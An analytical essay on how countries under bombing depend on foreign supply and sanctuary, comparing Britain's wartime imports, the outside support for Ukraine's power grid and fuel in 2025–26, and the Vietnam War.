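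It is hard to say how much this expectation strengthened Britain's will to fight. The government had no firm American promise when it rejected any settlement with Germany in the summer of 1940, so that decision can't have depended on one. But the expectation did affect the kind of war Britain could plan, because ministers could order aircraft and tanks for 1942 without knowing how they would pay for them.

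### The damage from bombing and the need for imports

*War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) reports that the bombing killed about 41,000 people in the year to July 1941, seriously injured a similar number and left a million homeless. The bombing's direct effect on production was much smaller. Electricity consumption, which the paper uses as a rough measure of activity in the bombed cities, fell by 10 to 25 percent immediately after raids. It returned to normal within ten days in nearly all cases, although Coventry took six weeks. A city that lost a quarter of its output and recovered steadily over ten days would have lost a little more than one normal day's production.

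Defending against the raids took more resources. By 1941 about 700,000 people were working full time in air-raid precautions and the emergency services, and another 1.5 million part time. Harrison and Voth argue that putting resources into home defence left Britain weaker in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Far East, but they point out that total war production rose in both 1940 and 1941.

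Britain needed imports for much more than replacing what bombing destroyed. Before the war it imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, oils and fats, butter, cheese and sugar. Imports provided about two-thirds of the calories its people ate. Britain also imported almost all its oil, about 95 percent of its timber, and all the bauxite it used to make aluminium for aircraft.

These figures show what Britain would have lost if the supply route had closed, whereas the electricity figures show what it did lose to bombing. They still suggest that the sea route was the more important target. Repair crews could often restart a damaged factory within days, but Britain could not produce the oil it needed or quickly double its wheat harvest.

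Air power also affected the sea route directly. After the fall of France, Britain could make little use of its east coast ports, so ships had to unload in the west. They waited longer at crowded docks, and the railways had to carry their cargoes further. These delays reduced how much each ship could deliver in a year.

### The submarine campaign against the supply route

Sinking a merchant ship destroys its cargo and prevents the ship from carrying any more. Even ships that avoid attack deliver less, because they must wait for convoys, travel at the speed of the slowest vessel and take longer routes. Churchill told Roosevelt in December 1940 that convoys, detours, longer distances and port congestion had together cut the useful capacity of existing shipping by about a third.

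Between June 1940 and December 1941 Britain lost ships able to carry about seven million tons, or roughly 36 percent of its merchant fleet. In August 1940 a typical convoy had only two or three escorts, compared with eight to ten in the First World War, partly because the navy was guarding against an invasion.

Weir's *German Submarine Blockade, Overseas Imports, and British Military Production* gives the tonnage of dry-cargo imports, which exclude oil. The table shows the totals in millions of tons and the two largest government programmes within them. The Ministry of Supply handled raw materials for industry.

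| Imports | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food programme | 19.3 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Supply programme | 22.1 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| All dry cargo | 41.9 | 30.5 | 22.9 | 26.4 | 25.1 |

Britain's imports fell by 45 percent between 1940 and 1942. Submarines caused only part of this, since Britain had also lost nearby European suppliers and needed many ships for military operations. The reduction lasted for years, unlike the short drops in output after most air raids.

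American entry into the war initially made the route more dangerous. It gave German submarines many more targets, and at first the United States had no convoys along its east coast and did not black out the lights on shore. Between December 1941 and June 1942 the Allies lost more than 4.5 million gross tons of ocean-going ships. Now under attack itself, the United States had needs that competed with Britain's for several months, and its army took some of the weapons that factories were making for Britain.

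British arms production rose sharply even as imports fell, so Weir doubts the claim in several well-known histories that the submarines nearly won. He quotes the military historian Basil Liddell-Hart, who thought that Britain had "narrowly escaped defeat". Weir also cites the wartime planner Austin Robinson, who thought that the main limit on production was industrial capacity in 1940 and 1941 and labour from late 1942, and that shipping was the tightest limit only at certain moments.

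Weir explains how this was possible for the main raw materials. Iron ore imports fell from 5.2 million tons in 1939 to 1.9 million in 1943, but Britain mined more ore at home, imported more finished steel and exported less. As a result, the supply of finished steel rose from 12.6 million tons to between 13.7 and 14 million. Britain also imported more finished aluminium and less bauxite, which takes up far more space per ton of metal. Its supply of newly made aluminium more than tripled over the same period. Timber was harder to replace. Imports fell from 9.5 million tons a year before the war to 1.75 million in 1943, while home production grew from 0.5 million to 3.75 million.

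British farmers ploughed up grassland, and the area under crops grew from 8.3 million acres in 1939 to 13.7 million in 1944. People ate more bread and potatoes and less sugar, fish and fruit. Harrison and Voth report that average calories per person hardly changed during the war. Apart from a dip at the end of 1939, food stocks never fell below their pre-war level. Harrison and Voth estimate that growing more food at home and changing the diet saved 50 million tons of shipping space.

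This evidence makes it hard to argue that Britain was close to starvation or industrial collapse, but it does not show that the country could have managed without the route. Weir's figures measure the effect of losing part of Britain's imports. They do not show what losing nearly all of them would have done, because every substitution depended on some imports getting through. Importing finished steel instead of iron ore saved shipping only because mills overseas could make the steel. Growing more wheat at home could not replace imported oil, and oil imports rose between 1941 and 1944 while dry cargo imports fell.

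The submarine campaign therefore came closer than the bombing to defeating Britain, though the import and food figures suggest it did not come very close. It threatened supplies that Britain could not replace at home, and once dry-cargo imports had halved, the country had much less room to adjust further. Enough ships still arrived to keep people fed and factories running.

The United States also did much to keep the route open. The main Allied and neutral countries began the war with just over 30 million gross tons of shipping and lost 21.5 million to enemy action. Better convoy protection and air cover reduced the losses, and from 1943 American shipyards built more than enough to replace them. Lend-lease included ships worth more than $2,100 million for the Commonwealth.

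### Britain's own production and air defence

A competing explanation is that Britain endured mostly because of its own factories and defences. A 1945 newspaper report, *Munitions Output*, quotes Oliver Lyttelton, the British minister of production, as saying that the United Kingdom made 72 percent of the Commonwealth's munitions. He stressed that it did so under bombing and with its raw-material imports cut in half. His figure is close to Allen's 69.5 percent. The British share was more than 90 percent in the first 16 months of the war. British industry made nearly all the fighters that fought the Battle of Britain in summer 1940, when Germany failed to win control of the sky.

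The bombing was also light compared with the later bombing of Germany. Harrison and Voth calculate that the Allies dropped more than 25 times as many tons of bombs on Germany as Germany dropped on Britain. Germany never built a fleet of four-engined heavy bombers, and in 1941 Hitler turned his main effort against the Soviet Union. Germany's limited means and changing priorities therefore helped Britain survive, along with Britain's own defences.

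This explanation is largely right for the Blitz itself. British fighters and anti-aircraft guns had forced the bombers to attack at night, when they seldom hit particular factories. Repair crews restored most production quickly. Neither achievement depended on lend-lease, and Britain still had few finished American weapons.

The British share of finished munitions overstates how self-sufficient the country was. A tank from a British factory counts as entirely British even if the factory used American machine tools and imported metal, and its workers ate Canadian wheat. Hall cautions that no overall percentage can measure the importance of the machine tools Britain bought in 1939 and 1940, which affected how fast it could make weapons and which types. He also credits North American food and raw materials with freeing British workers for the armed forces and war industry. These supplies came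 by a relatively short sea route, so they needed less shipping than supplies from most other places.

Supporters of the first view could answer that during the worst months of bombing Britain paid for most of these goods from its own savings rather than relying on aid. This fairly corrects accounts in which lend-lease rescued Britain from the Blitz. But it does little to weaken the argument that Britain needed outside supply, because South African gold could buy American aircraft only while American factories were making them and ships could carry them across the Atlantic.

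## How Ukraine's power system is kept running from abroad

Britain could store wheat and oil and live on its stocks through a month of heavy shipping losses. Electricity is much harder to store, so power stations have to generate it at almost the same moment people use it. A country that can't generate enough must import power over existing lines or cut some customers off. Ukraine has done both under Russian bombing. It also depends on other countries for much of the equipment that repairs its grid, for nearly all its petrol and diesel, and for the only missiles it has that can stop ballistic ones.

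A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity supply, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A plant that runs at that rate for an hour delivers one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of electricity, or 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh).

### The winter of 2025–26

Russia intensified its attacks on Ukraine's power stations and transmission lines in October 2025. *Racing against the next winter*, an April 2026 study by OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, estimates that the strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity over the heating season, more than half of what Ukraine had available beforehand. Russia hit almost every power station except the nuclear ones.

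The 9 GW may include some double counting. In October 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) put Ukraine's three working nuclear plants at 7.7 GW, half of the country's capacity. That leaves about 7.7 GW for all the other plants, less than the 9 GW they reportedly lost to damage. Either the IEA's total omits some plants, or the damage figure counts a unit again each time Russia hits it after a repair.

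Many apartment blocks in Kyiv get their heating from combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe hot water to nearby buildings. Neighbouring countries could send electricity but not hot water. Several times that winter, outages lasting days left about 6,000 of the city's roughly 11,000 apartment buildings without heat, and some homes cooled to 12°C. In early February Russia destroyed the Darnytska plant, permanently cutting off the heat supply to about 1,100 buildings.

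OSW concludes that Russia again failed to paralyse Ukraine's power system as a whole, though some cities went more than 24 hours at a time without power. From mid-March, households had unrestricted electricity on some days.

### Electricity imports and their limit

Ukraine synchronised its grid with the continental European network in March 2022, within weeks of the invasion, which lets it import power from the European Union (EU). The table combines monthly figures from *The last month of winter became a record for electricity imports*, by the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, with daily figures from UA.News' *Ukraine has completely halted electricity exports*. The last column shows each amount divided by the number of hours in the period.

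| Period | Imports, GWh | Average power, GW |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 244 | 0.36 |
| November 2025 | 415 | 0.58 |
| January 2026 | about 896 | 1.20 |
| February 2026 | 1,263 | 1.88 |
| 8 February 2026 (record day) | 50.6 | 2.11 |
| 20 November 2026 | 5.7 | 0.24 |
| 21 November 2026 | 19.6 | 0.82 |
| 26 November 2026 | 7.0 | 0.29 |

Ukraine's electricity imports tripled from 415,000 MWh in November 2025 to 1.26 million MWh in February 2026. OSW estimates that imports covered about a fifth of the country's consumption during the winter months.

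In February, grid operators limited imports to 2.45 GW for Ukraine and Moldova together, and DiXi Group puts Ukraine's share at about 2.1 GW. Ukraine's imports averaged 1.9 GW, about 90 percent of that share, and on 8 February the lines ran at their limit almost all day. At the worst moments the power system was 5 to 6 GW short, more than twice what the lines could bring in, so imports alone could not have prevented the blackouts, however much Ukraine's neighbours were willing to sell.

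Earlier in the winter, the obstacle to imports was price. Ukraine buys most of its imported electricity on a commercial market, and the Ukrainian regulator capped what buyers could pay. Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter* reports that imports averaged about 775 MW before 17 January, when the regulator raised the cap to about €300 per MWh, and more than 1,700 MW afterwards. Frost and new damage also increased demand in those weeks, so the higher cap can't account for the whole rise. But the rise suggests that traders had left some usable line capacity unused while they could earn more elsewhere. Like Britain in 1940, Ukraine had to be able to pay for imports as well as bring them in.

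The IEA sees little scope for raising the limit on electricity imports in the near term. Ukraine's energy ministry hopes to add 1.5 GW over two years by building new lines to Romania, Poland and Slovakia.

### Threats from Hungary and Slovakia

Hungary supplied 49 percent of Ukraine's imported electricity in February 2026, and Slovakia supplied another 18 percent. Both governments were in dispute with Ukraine over the Druzhba pipeline, which carried Russian oil to them across Ukrainian territory. The oil had stopped flowing at the end of January after Russia shelled a pumping station at Brody, in western Ukraine. The two governments threatened to halt electricity exports to Ukraine unless oil deliveries resumed.

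The threat was serious because Hungary and Slovakia together supplied an average of about 1.3 GW that month, and Romania and Poland could not have replaced this supply. Unused capacity on all of Ukraine's import routes averaged only about 0.2 GW. If imports were a fifth of consumption, losing the Hungarian and Slovak share would have cut Ukraine's electricity by roughly an eighth in the coldest part of the winter.

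Neither country restricted its exports. Slovakia ended an agreement to provide emergency power, but OSW reports that Ukraine had seldom used it. Traders had reason to keep selling because Ukrainian prices were well above those in neighbouring markets. It is less clear whether this restrained the two governments.

Ukraine has dozens of foreign backers, but it can import electricity only through lines from five neighbouring countries, two of which have had disputes with it.

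### Donated equipment and the people to install it

A town whose transformers have burned out cannot use imported power. Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter homes safely, and a grid has thousands of them. The European Commission lists more than 7,000 transformers among the EU's donations, as well as more than 11,000 generators and six autotransformers, which are large units that connect high-voltage lines of different voltages. In December 2025 the Commission moved an entire thermal power station from Lithuania to Ukraine, with enough capacity to supply about a million people.

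Much of the money for repairs goes through the Ukraine Energy Support Fund, which governments and international bodies set up in April 2022 to buy equipment for Ukrainian energy companies. According to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Over EUR 1.6 Billion Contributed to the Ukraine Energy Support Fund* (2025), 36 partners had paid in €1,613 million by the end of 2025. More than a fifth of that arrived in December 2025, when the damage was already severe, and most requests that month were for equipment to restore local grids.

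Foreign money and equipment did not always add to Ukraine's electricity supply. In February 2026, The Kyiv Independent's *As Ukrainians freeze, donated energy equipment sits unused* described generating units that had stood unconnected for months or years. The American aid agency USAID gave the state nuclear company a mobile power plant in early 2023, which the company took 16 months to start, partly because some components were missing. In Obukhiv, a town near Kyiv, two donated cogeneration units (small plants that produce both electricity and heat) arrived in December 2024 and were still idle. The town took nine months to revise its plan for connecting them, and the local grid company then found the plan full of errors.

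The newspaper's sources gave several reasons for such delays. The army had called up many of the specialists who could install the units. Wartime rules kept most foreign technicians out of the country, so they had to advise remotely. Some town governments could not pay for installation or fuel, and safety rules slowed connections to a damaged grid. Jakub Kucera, who manages boiler houses in Ukraine for a Czech investment firm, complained that donors concentrated on "the sexy thing", meaning the unit itself, and gave too little thought to who would run it.

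Nobody knows how much equipment was idle, so nobody can calculate how many blackouts it could have prevented. Ukraine's patrons mostly sent equipment and left Ukrainians to install it, whereas China sent North Vietnam tens of thousands of engineering troops along with its goods.

Donors allowed Ukraine to build up stocks of spare parts. According to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026), partners delivered 1,713 tonnes of equipment to its storage hubs during the reporting period, while the hubs sent 3,336 tonnes to energy companies. Ukraine was evidently using up reserves from earlier deliveries. These reserves kept repairs going through the worst weeks, but they would eventually run out without new supplies.

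### Petrol, diesel and natural gas

Ukraine depends on foreign fuel even more than on foreign electricity. In April 2022 Russia badly damaged the country's only working oil refinery, at Kremenchuk, and OSW believes the refinery shut down permanently in June 2025 after further attacks. Ukraine now imports almost all its petrol and diesel. It imported 8.2 million tonnes in 2025, 8.3 percent more than the year before.

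The power cuts increased demand for imported fuel. When the grid fails, hospitals, shops and apartment blocks switch on generators that burn petrol or diesel. Fuel imports reached nearly a million tonnes a month in December 2025 and January 2026, and February's total was almost 50 percent higher than a year earlier. OSW thinks generators were the main cause. Donated generators may therefore be useful only as long as other countries keep delivering fuel.

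Russia has also destroyed fuel depots across Ukraine, which prevents traders from building large reserves, so the country depends on steady deliveries. These have continued so far, mainly because the fuel comes from many suppliers and over many roads and railways. The largest source in 2025, the Polish company Orlen's refineries in Poland and Lithuania, provided 28 percent. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop fuel deliveries too, but Ukraine could easily have replaced the small amounts involved.

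Ukraine produces most of its natural gas and imports the rest. In 2025 it produced 17.7 billion cubic metres, only about 7 percent less than in 2024 despite heavy attacks, and its net imports were 6.3 billion. Grants and loans from international partners covered 70 percent of what the state company Naftogaz paid for its imports. Two-thirds of the imported gas came through Hungary and Slovakia, which made Ukraine's gas supply, like its electricity imports, vulnerable to decisions by those two governments.

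Gas can be stored, however, and Ukraine has been reducing its exposure. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Gas Transmission System Operators of Ukraine and Poland Agree* (2026) reports that the two countries' pipeline companies planned to raise import capacity from Poland to 18.4 million cubic metres a day by the end of April 2026. At full use, that route could carry 6.7 billion cubic metres a year, slightly more than Ukraine's net imports in 2025. Ukraine also began the winter of 2026–27 with almost 16 billion cubic metres in storage.

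### Patriot missiles and the war with Iran

Air defence determines how much equipment and fuel Ukraine needs. OSW notes that a drone carries too little explosive to destroy a large power station, and that crews can usually repair drone damage within a day. Ballistic missiles do far more harm, and Ukraine can stop them only with the PAC-3, an interceptor fired by the American Patriot system.

From February 2026, the American and Israeli war on Iran drew on the same stock of PAC-3 interceptors. Manufacturers could make about 620 a year, and the armies in the Middle East used more than that in the war's first two weeks. Ukraine had received about 650 in four years. In its April study, OSW called the coming shortage potentially the most serious consequence of the Iran war for Ukraine, and warned that in the worst case Ukraine could lose key power and heating plants.

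Patriot missiles did run short. In August, an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026), cited an American defence official and a NATO official on the state of American supplies. An unnamed Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the country had ten Patriot missiles left on 7 October, and only a few after the next attacks. Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, reports that Ukraine stopped 7 percent of ballistic missiles that month.

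This rate is about what the deliveries would allow. UA.News' *Ukraine Receives Only 12 Patriot Missiles a Month, According to The Independent* reports average deliveries of 12 a month and a Russian capacity of up to 150 ballistic missiles a month. Even if every interceptor hit its target, Ukraine could stop only 8 percent of 150 missiles. Estimates of Russia's capacity vary a good deal.

Ukraine did much better against slower weapons. In the attack of 20 November 2026, its air force reported shooting down 79 of 84 cruise missiles and 380 of 404 drones, or 94 percent of each. It reported shooting down just three ballistic missiles and did not say how many Russia had launched.

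Money could not solve the problem quickly. On 30 October, according to Fakti.bg's *The Daily Telegraph*, the United States approved the sale of 500 more PAC-3 missiles, for which Canada, Germany and Norway will pay $2.1 billion. President Zelensky expects the first to arrive in several years. Allies had also paid for about 60 missiles that the United States had not yet allowed to leave. Because the Patriot is an American weapon, a European government needs Washington's approval even to send missiles from its own stores.

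President Trump explained the limited supply of missiles by saying "We need them ourselves". Britain had the same difficulty with American supplies once the United States entered the Second World War. In Ukraine's case, the United States was short of missiles because of a war in which Ukraine had no part.

It is less certain that Washington held missiles back to put pressure on Kyiv. *Ukraine's Air Defense Disadvantage* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, suggests that American annoyance at Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries could delay future deliveries. It also predicts that the shortage will weaken Ukraine in peace talks. Low production and the Iran war can explain most of the shortfall, though they don't fully explain why paperwork delayed missiles that had already been paid for. Whatever the motive, Ukraine had no other supplier, because European systems could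 not fill the gap.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Russia began a new campaign against the grid at the end of the summer. The Centre for Economic Strategy (CES), a Ukrainian think tank, counted more than 1,000 attacks on energy infrastructure between September and late November, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine stops electricity exports as Russian attacks strain power grid*. The energy ministry had counted nearly 6,000 in the first four years of the war, or about 120 a month. If the two counts use similar definitions, the rate nearly tripled.

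On 3 November Russia hit energy facilities in ten regions and stopped three thermal power stations belonging to DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* reported that many residents had begun to leave Kyiv because they feared the winter. Eight days later Russia struck six of the large substations where transformers pass power between lines, according to Shakhova (2026) in *Russia strikes 6 major power substations, causing outages across Ukraine*.

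Russia had also attacked the transmission network heavily the winter before. OSW reports that Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the grid operator's facilities between 1 January and 24 February 2026. Such strikes cut the links between working power stations and their customers. h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest, relays an Institute for the Study of War report about an intercepted Russian plan to do this systematically. The aims were to disconnect the nuclear plants from the grid and to cut off Kyiv's supply from outside the city.

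Some parts of Ukraine had more power than they could use while others had too little. In the first full week of November the country exported 61.4 GWh, an average of nearly 0.4 GW, even though some regions had rolling blackouts. CES explains that damaged transmission lines could not carry the surplus to where people needed it. The same damage limits imports, which enter in the west and have to cross the same network to reach the cities further east.

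Damage to the lines can also cancel out the benefit of imports. In November 2025, Russian shelling held back as much as 1,200 MW of nuclear output, according to IER's *Monthly Economic Monitoring of Ukraine* (2025). Imports that month averaged less than half that. When the loss was greatest, repairing a few lines would have given Ukraine more electricity than all its neighbours were sending.

On 20 November 2026 Russia struck the Western Ukrainian substation, a main entry point for electricity from the EU that also distributes power from two nuclear and two thermal plants. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine* reported that that night's strikes forced nuclear plants to reduce output and caused outages in ten regions and parts of Kyiv.

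Imports rose after this attack, from 5.7 GWh that day to 19.6 GWh the next. Exports stopped on 22 November. Either the damage to the substation was limited or other lines took over, and the authorities have not published details. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, said that even heavy damage there would not critically reduce imports. By 26 November imports had fallen to 7 GWh. Ukraine had used the European grid as an emergency reserve, drawing on it heavily for a few days. Imports had been much higher in February, when they averaged more than twice the 21 November level over the whole month.

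The repair fund was also short of money. It received nearly €800 million from donors in 2026 and signed contracts worth €200 million in October, its largest monthly total, but CES estimated it still needed about €450 million. That estimate predates the attacks of late November, so the shortfall has probably grown.

Russian attacks continued in early December, when the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Russia had struck energy facilities more than 40 times in three days and accused it of targeting repair crews. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Fix it, get hit again* that the grid operator was extending round-the-clock outages to most regions on 4 December. A DiXi Group forecast, published on 3 December in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*, expects shortages in 8 percent of the hours between November and March if the weather is moderate and Russia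 destroys little more generating capacity, and in 68 percent if the attacks intensify. Neither figure accounts for damaged substations that prevent available power from reaching a city.

### What Ukraine supplied for itself

The table separates Ukraine's own contribution from what came from abroad.

| Need | From Ukraine | From abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, winter 2025–26 | About four-fifths of consumption, with nuclear plants the largest source | About a fifth |
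| Repairs | The crews, and 3.5 GW of generation partly restored by March 2026 | Transformers, generators, spare parts and much of the money |
| Petrol and diesel | Very little | Nearly all, 8.2 million tonnes in 2025 |
| Natural gas, 2025 | 17.7 billion cubic metres | 6.3 billion cubic metres, much of it with foreign finance |
| Defence against drones | Machine-gun teams, interceptor drones and other methods | Some of the equipment |
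| Defence against ballistic missiles | Almost nothing | Patriot interceptors |

Ukrainians did most of the physical work of keeping the system running. Energy workers restored power to almost 15 million customers in November 2026, though this total probably counts many households that lost power repeatedly more than once. By March 2026 Ukraine had also brought online about 900 MW of distributed generation, or many small plants in place of a few large ones. An attacker needs far more weapons to destroy fifty small plants than one big one. Donors supplied some of these units, but Ukrainians had to find sites for them, connect them and keep them supplied with gas.

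The nuclear plants mattered more than any foreign supplier. Their 7.7 GW is almost four times what Ukraine could import in February. The plants survived partly through Ukrainian effort and partly because Russia chose not to bomb the reactors.

Ukraine could arguably have done without foreign electricity. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine has completely halted electricity exports* notes that the country sold more power than it bought in October 2026, during the bombing. In mild weather and with rationing, its own stations could evidently meet most of the demand they were able to reach. They could not do so in February 2026, when the weather was freezing and the grid had already suffered cascading failures. Without imports, the blackouts then would have been deeper by about a fifth of total consumption. The government might still have survived, as Ukrainians had already put up with long outages without demanding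 surrender.

It is much harder to see how Ukraine could have managed without foreign fuel. Its army, railways and farms run largely on diesel, as do the generators people use when the grid fails. Without suppliers, Ukraine might have built small refineries for its own crude oil, but even if it refined all of the crude it now exports, it would have replaced less than a tenth of the fuel it was buying. Those exports came to about 52,000 tonnes a month between October 2025 and February 2026, while imports of petrol and diesel averaged more than 680,000 tonnes a month in 2025.

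## Territory the attacker did not strike

Much of Ukraine's petrol and diesel comes from refineries in Poland and Lithuania. Russia has destroyed fuel depots all over Ukraine but has not bombed these refineries, although they are within range of its missiles. When a Ukrainian depot burns, the refineries can fill another. A factory that the attacker won't hit can keep replacing losses for as long as the war lasts, whereas a single shipment replaces only one.

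### What sanctuary protects

North Vietnam's air defences depended on factories that the United States did not bomb. Most of the thousands of anti-aircraft guns North Vietnam added between 1965 and 1967 came from the Soviet Union and China. American raids could destroy guns in North Vietnam but could not reduce the number that Soviet and Chinese factories made.

Forces also need somewhere safe to train. Under an agreement of December 1939, Canada trained more than 130,000 aircrew for the Commonwealth air forces during the war. Student pilots there had plenty of room and were out of reach of German fighters, and Britain could keep more of its own airfields for combat. Like lend-lease, the scheme came too late to help during the worst of the bombing. Its first graduates reached Britain in November 1940, after the Battle of Britain had ended.

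Ukraine has used foreign territory to repair equipment, shelter people and store data. Workshops in Poland, Lithuania and Slovakia repair Western tanks and guns that would be obvious targets in a Ukrainian depot. But the distance slows repairs. Of the 18 Leopard 2A6 tanks Germany sent in 2023, only a few were fit to fight by the end of the year, partly because repairs in Lithuania took so long.

At the end of 2025, more than four million people who had fled Ukraine had temporary protection in the EU, about a tenth of Ukraine's pre-war population. Ukraine does not have to feed them, heat their homes or defend them, but it has lost many workers and taxpayers, some of whom will never return.

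Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required the state to keep most of its data inside the country. Parliament changed the rules about a week before the invasion, and ministries, universities and banks began copying their records to servers abroad. By that summer, Amazon alone had taken in about ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes). Early in the invasion, a Russian missile struck a government data centre. A state can't easily govern without its land registry, tax rolls and pension records, even if its ministers survive, so these copies helped Ukraine withstand the bombing.

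### Why attackers leave it alone

Distance protected Canada and the United States from Germany, which had no bomber that could cross the Atlantic with a useful load and return. Distance protects much less now that several states have missiles that can reach other continents, and Russia, for example, could hit any arms factory in Europe.

A patron also has some legal protection. The United Nations Charter forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that giving weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. By that reasoning, shipping arms alone does not give the other side a legal ground for bombing the country that sent them.

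The Vietnam War suggests that law restrains an attacker much less than fear does. Laos was neutral under a treaty that the United States had signed in 1962, but North Vietnam moved troops and supplies through it, and the United States dropped a greater tonnage of bombs there than on North Vietnam, according to *To Hanoi and Back* (Thompson 2000), an official US Air Force history. China helped Hanoi far more than Laos did, but the United States did not bomb China. The obvious difference is that China had a huge army and, from 1964, nuclear weapons.

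The same fear seems to explain where Russian missiles land. On 13 March 2022, they killed at least 35 people at the Yavoriv training base, about 15 miles from Poland. Western armies had trained Ukrainian soldiers there before the invasion. Those armies have since done most of the training on their own territory, where a similar strike could bring all of NATO into the war.

An attacker that ignores such a border can lead a cautious neighbour to support its enemy. Egypt intervened in North Yemen in 1962 to support a republican government, newly installed by a coup, against royalist rebels. *How Insurgencies End*, a RAND study (Connable and Libicki, 2010), reports that Saudi Arabia refused the royalists military aid for the first six months. Egyptian aircraft then bombed Saudi villages, and in April 1963 the Saudis began to give the royalists money and political support. Within about a year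 of the coup, the war had reached a stalemate. Egypt eventually lost more than 25,000 troops.

### American restrictions in North Vietnam

Strikes within thirty miles of Hanoi or the Chinese border needed President Johnson's personal approval. Hanoi is only about 85 miles in a straight line from the border crossing at Dong Dang, so these two zones covered well over half of North Vietnam's main railway to China. The ten-mile zone around Haiphong included the country's main port.

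Thompson shows that after eighteen months of bombing under these rules, the port, the capital and even the airfields were still largely intact. The Air Force had proposed attacking all of them at the outset with B-52s, heavy bombers that could carry roughly ten times the load of a fighter and bomb at night or through cloud. Johnson kept all aircraft away from the main cities for months, then allowed only fighters near them. The delay gave North Vietnam time to disperse its oil before the Americans attacked the main storage tanks in the summer of 1966.

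Johnson and his advisers had the Korean War in mind. In 1950 China had sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers into Korea as American forces approached its border. In the spring of 1965 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, sent Washington a message through Pakistan and later through British diplomats. He said China would not start a war with the United States, but if the Americans bombed China, the war would have no limits. Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns he had also worried that North Vietnam might have secret treaties with its patrons, and that bombing one of the targets he approved might trigger them.

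He worried about Soviet ships as well. On 2 June 1967 American aircraft hit the freighter *Turkestan* at the port of Cam Pha and killed a crew member. Moscow protested, and Washington first denied the attack, then admitted it. Mining or bombing Haiphong would have made such incidents much more likely.

*Air Power and Limited War* (Clodfelter, 1987), a doctoral thesis by an American air force officer, describes how Johnson's aims in Vietnam conflicted. Clodfelter calls an aim "positive" if a state can achieve it by using force and "negative" if it can achieve it only by limiting force. Johnson's positive aim was a stable, non-communist South Vietnam, and his main negative aim was to keep China and the Soviet Union from intervening directly. Every increase in bombing that might have served the positive aim also raised the risk that they would intervene.

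China and the Soviet Union therefore protected North Vietnam in a way that counts of trucks and missiles don't measure. But the protection largely stopped at the Chinese border. By China's own figures, American bombs killed about 1,100 of its troops stationed in North Vietnam, and neither government treated those deaths as grounds for open war.

Factors other than North Vietnam's patrons also limited the American bombing. Clodfelter reports that civilian and military leaders were reluctant to target civilians, and that monsoon weather hampered flying for six months of each year. Some officials thought Hanoi would have more reason to negotiate while it still had something to lose. Without China and the Soviet Union, the United States would probably have bombed harder and sooner, but it might still have spared the centre of Hanoi.

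It is also unclear how much a harder bombing campaign would have achieved. Thompson thinks the B-52s could have done far more damage to many targets from the beginning. Clodfelter puts more weight on how little outside help the guerrilla war in the South needed. These views are compatible, since bombing can destroy a great deal without changing a government's mind. But North Vietnam's patrons had helped to limit Rolling Thunder, which the country endured, and nobody knows how it would have fared under the campaign the Air Force wanted.

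### What changed in 1967 and 1972

In the spring of 1967 Johnson approved attacks on more industrial plants and power stations, and on some of the airfields. He loosened the restrictions further in August, when commanders were due to complain about them to a Senate subcommittee under John Stennis. American aircraft bombed the Doumer Bridge in Hanoi on 11 August and then attacked railway targets inside the border zone, some within ten miles of China. On 21 August Chinese fighters shot down two US Navy aircraft that had strayed over the border after a raid, but China did not retaliate further.

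This suggests that the danger at the border was smaller than Johnson feared, though it doesn't prove he was wrong in 1965. He added targets a few at a time and still left Haiphong's docks and the ships there alone, so Beijing and Moscow could see that he was not trying to destroy the country. Clearing a list of targets in one week might have looked very different to them.

In 1972 President Nixon did most of what Johnson had refused to do. He mined Haiphong in May and sent B-52s against targets around Hanoi in December. According to Clodfelter, many of the political controls were gone because Nixon had improved relations with China and the Soviet Union, American ground troops were leaving, and North Vietnam had openly invaded the South.

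Nixon had visited Beijing in February 1972, and the Soviet government went ahead with a summit in Moscow two weeks after he mined the harbour where its ships unloaded. China and the Soviet Union kept sending aid to North Vietnam, but they were no longer willing to risk as much to protect it from bombing. A patron can thus keep supplying a bombed country while doing much less to protect it, especially if the patron wants something from the attacker.

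Some protection remained because the Americans still did not bomb Soviet or Chinese territory and, Thompson writes, largely spared Hanoi and Haiphong themselves even in 1972. By then, laser-guided bombs had made it easier to hit a bridge or power station without destroying the streets around it.

### Sanctuary at home

A country can create some sanctuary inside its own borders without outside help. It can split a factory among many small workshops, send people from the cities to the countryside, or move production to regions the attacker can't reach. In 1941 the Soviet Union, by its own count, moved more than 1,500 large factories in five months, mostly to the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia, beyond the range of most German bombers.

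The Soviet Union could move factories out of range because it was so large. Britain had no region entirely out of range once Germany held the French coast. Smaller countries can disperse production, but small workshops need more transport and more skilled supervisors than one large plant, and some equipment, such as a steel furnace or a large transformer, can't be split up.

Safe areas inside a country also shrink as the attacker's reach grows. Early in the war many Ukrainians went to the west of the country because it was much safer than Kyiv or Kharkiv. Russia has since struck large substations there too. It now has enough drones and missiles to attack the whole of Ukraine at once, but attacking nearby eastern Poland still carries a political risk. Better aim has a similar effect, because the attacker can hit a hidden workshop once it finds it.

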